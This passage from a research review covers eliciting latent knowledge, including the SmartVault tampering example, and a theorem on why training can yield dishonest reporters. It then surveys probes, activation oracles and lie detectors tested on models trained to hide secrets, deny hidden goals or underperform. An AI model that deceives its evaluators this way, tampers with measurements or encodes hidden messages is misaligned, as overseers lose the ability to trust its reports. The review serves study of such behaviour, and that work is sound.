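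A direct test would have to find a variable inside a network and show that it mediates between two parts of the data and that each part determines it. None of the studies above attempts this. By early 2023, Wentworth had run only fairly simple checks, based on the older idea of information at a distance, on small networks that read handwritten digits. Wentworth defended this by arguing that experiments are worth running when they help correct the theory, and that producing evidence to persuade outsiders could wait.

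### Shared data or a shared world

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. It could be the world, or it could be the human view of the world, since people wrote the text, took the photographs and chose what to mention in the captions. *Representing Beauty* (2025) argues that humans put their own representations into language, art and even routine captions, which lets networks reach those representations more quickly. Koepke and colleagues likewise say that we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that convergence between models doesn't by itself establish a single underlying reality.

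Mathematical results show that, under some conditions, a shared world is enough for different networks to learn the same representation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of a thing from another view of it. It proves that two such networks, trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation up to a rotation. The proof assumes that both kinds of data depict one world and that the pairs of views used in training relate the same states of that world.

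Real images and text may not meet those conditions. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that no linear map, including rotations, aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this misalignment to the data and expect it to persist at any scale. Good performance does not guarantee convergence either. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proves perfect convergence for a simplified type of network, but also shows that most solutions with the lowest possible error lack this property.

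To test whether convergence comes from the world or from human data, researchers would need to compare models trained on different records of the same world, none of them selected or described by people. One network might learn from automatic weather radar and another from microphones at the same sites. If both developed a variable for storms, and each network's variable could be worked out from the other's, the world would be the likely cause. If human data is responsible for convergence, agreement should fall towards the level of untrained networks. Existing comparisons between networks and brains come closer to this test than comparisons between two networks, because brains don't learn to see from captions. Huh and colleagues cite substantial similarity between networks and brains, but also evidence that it depends heavily on the training data. Vision models also learn from photographs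 taken by people.

A simulated world would allow a stricter version of the test. Wentworth's original plan, from 2021, was to train networks on simulations whose abstractions researchers already knew, then check whether each network had found the natural latents. The simulation would have to be built from particles or something similar, because a programmer who builds it from ready-made trees and cars has already put in the human concepts.

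The cause of convergence may matter little in practice for an AI that learns mostly from human writing, since it will pick up many human concepts either way. The cause matters more for systems that learn mainly by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. If human data explains most of the agreement seen so far, those systems could drift away from human concepts as they improve.

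## Eliciting latent knowledge: the problem and a proof of its difficulty

An AI could share every human concept and still give people false answers. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that nobody can check. The standard statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment.

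### The SmartVault

The example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI controls its locks, alarms and other machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate how good the predicted videos look. The AI learns to predict their ratings and searches for the actions that lead to the video with the highest predicted rating.

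Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge a plan only by its video. Suppose the vault stops a robber under one plan, while under another the robber takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. If both plans produce the same video, the search has no basis for selecting the one that keeps the diamond.

However, the predictor could hardly predict that the camera would still show a diamond after a theft unless its calculation took the tampering into account. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, so they consider only clear cases, in which an AI correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but denies that the event happened.

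Extra cameras would help for a while, but the AI would then search for plans that look good on all of them. The owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues would instead add a *reporter* to the predictor. This extra part of the network reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People could train the reporter by letting a weaker AI run the vault, so that they can always tell what happened, and rewarding answers that match their own.

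At least two different reporters would get a perfect score. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. They agree whenever people can tell what happened, which covers all the training data. If the diamond is gone but the plan makes the video still show it in place, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

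Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If people wrongly label the diamond as safe even once, training favours the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the simulator matches the label.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a case in which it would produce a bad reporter. The case can be unlikely as long as it is possible, because the researchers want a method that works however training shapes the network. A solution must also use only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone. In most of their cases, both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets.

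In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tampers with the camera in ways another person would miss, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer loses points. The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a far more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws. It does as well in training as the direct translator, but it misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

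The builder can also penalise complexity. A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's variables and human ones. The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, but the mapping may keep growing until the simulator is simpler and the penalty favours it.

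A more ingenious proposal penalises reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's calculation. Facts about the diamond should come earlier in the calculation than facts about the video, so an honest reporter should be able to answer sooner. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can tell whether the robber will take it. The quickest reporter therefore answers "safe" whether or not the diamond is stolen.

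The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered the public prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that could handle the known counterexamples (*Prizes for ELK proposals*, 2022). It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The winning proposals overcame the counterexamples already published, but ARC found new ones for all the main families of proposals.

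Several entrants suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers help another AI with some task, since honest answers should contain information that a human simulator's answers lack. But a reporter could use its answers as a code. For example, if people can't check what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can choose its answers about the moon to encode useful data about something else.

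Other entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. They hoped that a small update would keep an honest reporter honest. ARC describes this idea as common among machine learning researchers. The breaker supposes that a predictor starts to use an entirely new prediction method alongside the old one. The reporter might need a large addition to translate the new method, but a much smaller one to simulate a human in those cases.

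Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. After the contest, Xu put the chance of solving the whole problem at about one third. ARC has since turned to predicting a network's behaviour from its structure.

These counterexamples are informal arguments rather than mathematical proofs. A single one can defeat a whole family of strategies, but none shows that a strategy would fail on a real network.

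### Drawing the problem as a causal diagram

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one class of training strategies can't guarantee an honest agent. The paper uses *causal influence diagrams* to describe the problem. These are Bayes nets in which arrows stand for causal links, with extra nodes for an agent's decision and its utility. An arrow from a variable into the decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

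In the introductory example, an AI answers questions about the weather. Sunshine, Y, affects three measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The AI receives the measurements and a question, Q, and gives an answer, D. The utility, U, is the AI's training reward. A variable is *observable* for an agent that sees it directly when deciding, and *latent* for one that doesn't. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so it is latent for both the AI and its developers. The developers can base the reward only on what they observe, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to U.

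The AI may still know more than the developers about a variable that is latent for both. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its camera and laser-scanner readings to a human operator. The shapes of nearby objects are latent for both, but only the drone can interpret the laser readings.

The diagram can also represent changes in conditions, such as the AI moving to a hotter country or the wind gauge jamming at zero. Each change replaces the probabilities of some variables. An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses an optimal policy under every such change. For example, when such an agent learns that the gauge has jammed, it stops reporting "no wind" and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

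A training strategy consists of a reward, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm. It solves ELK if it produces an agent that answers questions, is robustly capable and is honest.

### Honesty and truthfulness

An answer is *truthful* if it is true. It is *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable. Let M^A be the agent's own model of the world, and let pa^D be what the agent observes when it decides. The answer y is honest if, for every other possible answer ŷ,

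$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \ge \Pr_{M^A}(Y = \hat y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D)$$

A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes be honest but wrong for lack of information. A referee who overrules the linesmen's correct reports, mistakenly thinking they took bribes, will also be honest but wrong, in this case because of a bad model of the situation.

Developers usually can't see what an AI believes, so they can't reward honesty directly. They can, however, reward true answers in the cases they can check. Friedl and colleagues investigate when this is equivalent to rewarding honesty, using a theorem about what capable agents must know.

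*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, however the agent was designed or trained. The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions.

The earlier umbrella decision shows how. With the utilities given there, the agent carries the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 40%. Suppose we tell the agent that, with probability q, someone will seed the clouds and make rain certain. If p is the ordinary chance of rain, the new chance is q + (1 − q)p. We raise q until the agent starts carrying the umbrella. If that happens at q = 1/7, then p must be 0.3.

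Changes to other variables reveal what causes what. Fixing a barometer's needle at "storm" doesn't bring rain, and an agent must take that into account to keep its regret low. In almost all environments that meet the theorem's conditions, perfect decisions reveal the exact causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility. If the agent has a small regret δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most proportional to δ.

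Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 follows from this. It applies when the agent's observations determine the answer, so that the true model gives the right answer a probability of 1. The agent's model then gives that answer a probability of at least 1 − Cδ, for some constant C. If Cδ is below one half, the agent considers the right answer the most probable, so an agent this capable is truthful exactly when it is honest.

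The condition is demanding. The weather AI would fail it if temperature, rainfall and wind left any doubt about the sunshine. The theorem also inherits a restriction from Richens and Everitt that the agent's decision must not affect its utility by changing the environment. A system that only answers questions can satisfy this restriction, but the SmartVault's choice of actions can't.

However, rewarding true answers also encourages honesty in cases the theorem doesn't cover. An agent rewarded only for true answers does best by giving the answer it thinks is most probable, even when it is unsure. The difficulty is what the agent learns to do when nobody can check its answers.

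### When the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

In practice the reward comes from an evaluator, E, which may be a person or another program. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always predicts this verdict an *evaluation simulator*. The human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person.

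Suppose an AI agent labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and an engineer, the evaluator, checks its labels. A mistake by the evaluator is *learnable* if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest.

For example, the AI may recognise a pattern that makes code faulty 95% of the time, while the engineer passes 80% of code with that pattern. Answering "correct" is then rewarded 80% of the time and answering "faulty" only 20%, so the AI maximises its reward by answering "correct". Random errors don't have this effect. If the engineer instead gets 10% of all verdicts wrong at random, they judge code with the pattern faulty 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time, so the honest answer, "faulty", is still rewarded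 more often.

The theorem almost restates its definitions, since the reward is for agreeing with the evaluator and a robustly capable agent is one that gets as much reward as possible. But it does show that developers cannot rely on a more capable agent to tell the truth when the engineer is wrong. Their obvious response is to train only on code that the engineer can judge without error.

### When the feedback is perfect

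Theorem 5.2 covers this response. Suppose the engineer judges all the training code correctly but would miss subtle faults in adversarial code, which somebody has written to hide its flaws. Friedl and colleagues compare two goals that an agent might have learned:

$$U = 1 \iff D = \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D), \qquad \tilde U = 1 \iff D = E$$

An agent with goal U gives the answer most likely to be true, while an agent with goal Ũ gives the engineer's verdict. The two answers always match on the training code, so the same policies are best for both goals. On the adversarial code the answers sometimes differ, and when they do, a policy that is best for Ũ does badly by U.

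An agent that pursues Ũ everywhere, the evaluation simulator, gets a perfect training score, so the data provides no evidence against it. A training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents if it might produce any agent that is optimal on the training data. Such a strategy might produce the evaluation simulator, so it can't guarantee an honest agent.

This is a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Friedl and colleagues prove the same result for any two goals that are best served by the same policies in training but by very different ones elsewhere.

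Economists have long known how to design scoring rules that reward honesty. Such a rule pays a weather forecaster most, on average, for reporting the probabilities the forecaster believes. But the payment depends on the actual weather, whereas ELK requires an agent that stays honest after training, on questions whose answers nobody will ever score.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 5.2 rules out certainty but gives no probability of failure. It applies equally to a strategy that produces an evaluation simulator once in a million runs and to one that does so nearly every time.

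The proof also depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Once we assume this, we only need to show that a dishonest agent with a perfect training score exists, and Christiano and colleagues had already described one. The new proof makes their argument precise and extends it to evaluators that aren't human.

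The paper's abstract claims that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent, but the theorem doesn't establish this. A learning algorithm can use nothing but the agent's answers and still favour one of two agents that answer every training question alike, for instance because it tends to find simpler functions. Such an algorithm isn't indifferent, so the theorem doesn't cover it. ARC's penalties on complexity and computing time aren't indifferent either, so the case against them still rests on the breaker's informal examples.

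The theorem also does not apply to methods that look inside the network. A direct translator and a human simulator perform different calculations even when they give the same answers. Researchers have tested ways to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity.

### Recovering a world model from choices

The theorems about world models suggest another way to avoid relying on the reporter: infer what an agent has learned by observing its choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible for agents that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals. The choices of any such agent approximately determine the probability that each action will lead from one state of the world to another.

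Suppose a robot often uses a door that opens on some fraction p of attempts. We offer it a choice between two goals for a long series of attempts, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent robot pursues whichever goal is more likely to succeed, so the value of k at which it switches reveals p. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate satisfies

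$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With p = 0.7 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 for an optimal agent and 0.092 for one with δ = 0.5. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

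Richens and colleagues hope that such methods will help people supervise agents that know more than they do, but the theorem has large gaps when applied to ELK. It assumes that the agent observes the whole state of the world, so nothing is latent for the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond that case. The recovered model describes how the environment behaves, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent believes. Whoever runs the procedure must also state the goals in variables the agent can act on, such as "the door opens".

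### Ontology mismatch

Friedl and colleagues make a similar assumption. In their diagrams, the AI and its developers use the same variables, and every question refers to exactly one variable. This assumption fails when the AI and humans divide the world up differently, which is called *ontology mismatch*. The diamond-making machine discussed earlier, whose model contains only atoms, is one example. An AI might also forecast social trends without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which parts of the AI's model don't correspond to any concept people would recognise.

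Assuming shared variables doesn't weaken the impossibility result, because a strategy that can fail with shared variables has no guarantee in general. But the assumption hides how hard the result may be to get round. If the AI has a variable for "the diamond is in the vault", an honest reporter only has to look it up, so a preference for simple reporters should favour honesty. The breaker's reply to the complexity penalty worked only because translation could be arbitrarily complicated. A preference for simple reporters therefore helps most where the variables match, and it may favour the human simulator where they don't.

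Mismatch also undermines the definition of honesty, which compares the probabilities an agent gives to different values of Y. If Y isn't in the agent's model, those probabilities may not exist.

Christiano and colleagues came to this problem through another proposal, imitative generalisation. Very roughly, a search finds the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions, and people then use the improved model to label the training data. The breaker points out that the best model might drop the concepts "diamond" and "robber" altogether. People could then predict the video very well but not know how to use the model to tell whether the diamond is safe.

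Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the program that simulates our universe. People might take tens of thousands of years to discover its rules. But if they could watch it run, they might find the part that corresponds to everyday objects much sooner, and the right match might then be obvious. Christiano and colleagues don't have a procedure for recognising the right match in an arbitrary model, and they regard finding one as a central part of ELK.

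The theory of natural latents could supply part of the answer. If the person and the AI modelled some observations in the same way, and "the diamond is in the vault" were a natural latent over those observations, any latent the AI used to explain how they are connected would determine, at least approximately, whether the diamond is there. An honest translation would then exist, but it might be too hard to compute, as critics of natural abstractions warn, and training would still have to select the direct translator over the human simulator.

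## Experiments on reading what a model knows

The impossibility theorem doesn't cover methods that read a network's internal activity. To test such a method, researchers need a model that knows an answer it doesn't give. They train a model to hide a fact, or find one that already does, and use a separate task to check that the model can use the fact. Then they count how often the method recovers it. A high score is weak evidence for the method if asking the model directly works as well. The method also has to work on kinds of question or lie that were missing from its training data, because it is meant for questions that nobody has labels for.

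### Truth directions and unreliable models

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each word or part of a word, called its activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. Training one normally requires people to label examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), managed without labels. They wrote out each question twice, once with the answer "yes" (x⁺) and once with "no" (x⁻), and looked for the probe p that minimised

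$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from giving both a probability of one half. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. The formula treats true and false symmetrically, so someone still has to decide whether a high probability means true or false.

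In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann objected that many properties other than truth satisfy this formula. Suppose most people think Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe for "most people believe this" gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0, which is a perfect score. The formula therefore can't separate truth from popular belief, just as perfect feedback can't separate an honest reporter from a human simulator. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes trained with labels. Some that worked on plain statements did worse than chance on negated ones.

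In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on prompts that named "Alice", where the models answered correctly, and tested the probes on Bob's prompts. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The models' own answers had a much lower AUROC on Bob's prompts than on Alice's. The best probe recovered 89% of that gap, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on. A probe can therefore often distinguish true statements from false ones even when the model answers incorrectly, at least when the errors follow a simple rule.

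Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues studied a problem closer to the SmartVault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They made four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether an outcome occurred, but the measurements may all have been faked. In one dataset, the outcome is that a program works, and the measurements are its test results. The detector has to separate real successes from faked ones, with trusted labels only for easier cases that involve no tampering. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of perfect detection.

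### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another obeys an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The third gives advice that fits the user's gender but denies knowing the user's gender. On tasks that required the secret, the models did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompts.

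A smaller AI model then had to guess the secret. In the baseline, this guesser was given only a question and the model's answer, and the model usually refused when the question asked for the secret outright. Cywiński and colleagues had the most success with a method that doesn't read activations. They wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. The guesser was then right more than 90% of the time about the gender and the encoded instruction. Methods that read activations also beat the baseline on these two secrets, but by less, perhaps because a model can refuse a question without using its secret. Nearly every method failed on the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped.

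The way researchers plant a secret can make it artificially easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversation. This biased the activations towards the secret and made methods that read them look unrealistically good at finding the word. The published version mixes in ten times as much unrelated text.

### Activation oracles

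An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) make one from a copy of the model they want to study. They insert the original's activations at placeholder positions in the copy's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" They train the copy on about a million examples with known answers. In each example, the copy has to answer a question about the instructions the original was given, classify a text, or give the words just before or after the activations. None of the training activations come from a model with a planted secret.

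The oracle nevertheless named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The models' own replies to the same prompts did not reveal the secrets. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle matched or beat the best methods that use only text.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested oracles on models that had learned invented facts about 100 fictional people. Oracles for open models read the activations for a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva" and correctly named details such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14% of the time. The models themselves answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so asking works far better when a model isn't hiding anything.

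*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles' answers on unfamiliar tasks are often too vague to check, or confidently wrong when the oracles are pressed for details. Some apparent successes come from *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that, so anyone with the transcript could give the same answer without the oracle.

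In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) designed training questions that make text inversion less useful. Another AI split a model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, and the oracle had to answer using only the activations from the first. Together with other changes, this raised the chance-adjusted score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435. The improved oracles still hallucinate often, but asking a question repeatedly helps to identify guesses. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight out of ten answers agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement.

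An oracle can also learn not to report something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from the secret-keeping models themselves. For models that gave hints freely, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on the very model under investigation. A probe could still find the word inside the last of these oracles, so the information had reached it. The differences were smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret. The result is worrying because a real hidden goal might develop gradually during training, leaving no clean earlier version on which to train an oracle.

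*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need labelled answers. One model describes the activations in words, and another tries to rebuild them from the description. But the description isn't guaranteed to be true, because the two models might use words as a code, like the reporters that ARC's breaker described.

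### Probes that look for lies

A lie detector needs to do less than an oracle because it only judges whether a model believes what it has just written. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) doubted that earlier test models were lying. A model trained to deny knowing a user's gender may have learned only the wording of the denial. A model that was supposed to believe its users were female still treated them as male 23% of the time on new tasks.

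Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that state the secret in their written reasoning and then deny it in their answers. They compared these with models prompted to lie. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
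|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts stated under honest or deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. But the judge had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

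Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did much better on seven of these models and one of their own. They trained probes, some of which read many layers and words at once, on 163,016 transcripts. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, which can nearly always be recognised from the transcript or common knowledge. In the test, a model denied having a particular hidden goal. The same denial could be true of one model and false of another, so nobody could detect the lie from the text alone. The best kind of probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. It did worst, at 0.63, on a model trained to underperform at maths. Showing this model an example of its own behaviour raised the score to 0.93, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't believe it has the goal until it is shown one.

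Asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" worked as well as using the probe, provided the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie and ignored the answer it would actually give. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. The probes had a clearer advantage in catching AI agents at sabotage, where they reached 0.987. The best monitor that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and cost much more to run.

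Self-judgement also did well in Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 contest that scored lie detectors on ten datasets withheld from the entrants. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues report in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) that the winning entry with access to the models' internals used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. Their detector, which reads activations without training on labelled lies, averaged 0.657 on the eight datasets they could use, which would have put it 16th of 30.

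### A secret that nobody planted for the test

Chinese developers train their models to censor certain political topics, which gives researchers a more natural test. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, so they had at least some of the knowledge.

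Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model's answers included 26% of the relevant facts. After further training on examples of honesty unrelated to politics, they included 73%. The examples contained none of the censored facts, so the model must already have contained them. But training on ordinary conversations also made the answers more truthful, so part of the gain may come from weakening the censorship rather than teaching honesty. None of the methods eliminated false answers.

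The censored models were also good at recognising their own falsehoods when Casademunt and colleagues presented the answers as another model's work, judging them nearly as accurately as an uncensored model did. But when asked to confess to errors in its own last answer, the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Results therefore depend on how the model is asked, and a new method should have to beat the best way of asking.

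### Why a good score is weaker than a solution

A detector can score well by recognising how lies are worded. Al Zami and colleagues examined a benchmark in which a model falsely denies knowing the answers to dangerous questions. Almost all the lies denied knowledge, while most of the honest answers claimed it, so a rule that checks only whether a reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916. When they compared only replies with identical wording, the AUROC of scores based on honest and deceptive role-play fell to about 0.72, within the range for random readings of the activations. A score based on the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions reached 0.793, just above that range, but the same approach failed on another model. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found a different shortcut, in which its probes detected an instruction to deceive whether or not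 the model followed it.

Cooney and colleagues point out that planting a secret also involves a circularity. To show that a model believes what it denies, researchers must first detect the belief somewhere, for example in its reasoning. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method already detects, which excludes any model that conceals its knowledge everywhere. Even a verified belief may depend on the situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company to business customers and deny doing so. Their probe detected 94% of its denials to those customers, but only 2% when the prompt said the user was on the free tier. They suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is talking to free-tier users.

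To score the method, the experimenter also has to know the right answer. In nearly all these tests, the truth is also what a well-informed person would believe, so a probe for human belief could score as well as a probe for truth. The secrets are things people already have words for, such as a gender or a political event. These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about ontology mismatch.

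A stricter test would train a probe on labels from an evaluator who makes systematic mistakes, then score it on questions the evaluator gets wrong and the experimenter gets right. The harder questions used by Mallen and colleagues and the faked measurements used by Roger and colleagues are steps towards such a test. A probe that passed would have learned more than the evaluator's beliefs, but it might still have learned what the experimenter believes.

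## Predicting a network's behaviour from its structure: ARC's current work

After its ELK contest, ARC turned from training honest reporters to studying how a network arrives at its predictions. The SmartVault's network may predict that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because somebody will tamper with the camera. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to tell these cases apart by their causes, without having to ask the network questions. Researchers would first explain why the predicted video shows a diamond in ordinary cases, then treat any prediction that arises differently as suspect.

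This plan needs explanations that a computer can use, and ARC now works mostly on finding them. ARC judges an explanation by how well it helps predict what a network will do, which makes progress easier to measure. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor writes that ELK made philosophical sense to them but that they had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

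### Why rare failures need a different method

Suppose an AI fails catastrophically on one input in a million. The chance that 100,000 random tests all miss the problem is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%. If the AI then handles a billion requests, it will fail about a thousand times. Dangerous inputs may also become more common after testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) therefore studies how to estimate probabilities too small to measure by random sampling.

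ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how developers could use such estimates. A program checks each of the AI's outputs and marks it 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Developers would search for kinds of input on which the average mark is high, while training the AI to lower that average. Both steps require estimating the average, even when it is tiny.

Knowing how the system works can make a very low failure rate easier to estimate. Suppose the checker gives a 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The failure rate is then 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one failure, but about three million are enough to estimate the three separate rates, which can be multiplied to get the failure rate.

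### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC turned this hope into a conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. For every network architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the network's parameters there should be an explanation π, roughly no longer than θ itself, such that

$$E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - E_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, E_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big]$$

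M_θ(c, x) is the network's output on an input with two random parts, a context c and a remainder x. G estimates the average output over x for a given c. The right-hand side is the squared error from averaging the network's output over 1/ε² random values of x, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. G may use only about as much computing time as those runs. It must also be "mechanistic", since otherwise random sampling would trivially satisfy the principle.

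Without the context, there would be only one average to estimate, and the explanation could just state it. An explanation of limited length can't list the averages for a huge number of contexts, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

ARC aims only to match sampling, because some networks have little structure to exploit. It expects that a mechanistic method good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

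### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Mike Winer of ARC explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that the working rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. The rule applies to every part of a network as well as to the whole.

Winer gives the example of estimating what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and find that 520 do. A sampler estimates 52%. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that each number is equally likely to have an even or an odd number of prime factors, independently of the others. It adds the 520 to half of the unchecked numbers, which gives an estimate of 50.000002%. The true figure is very close to 50%.

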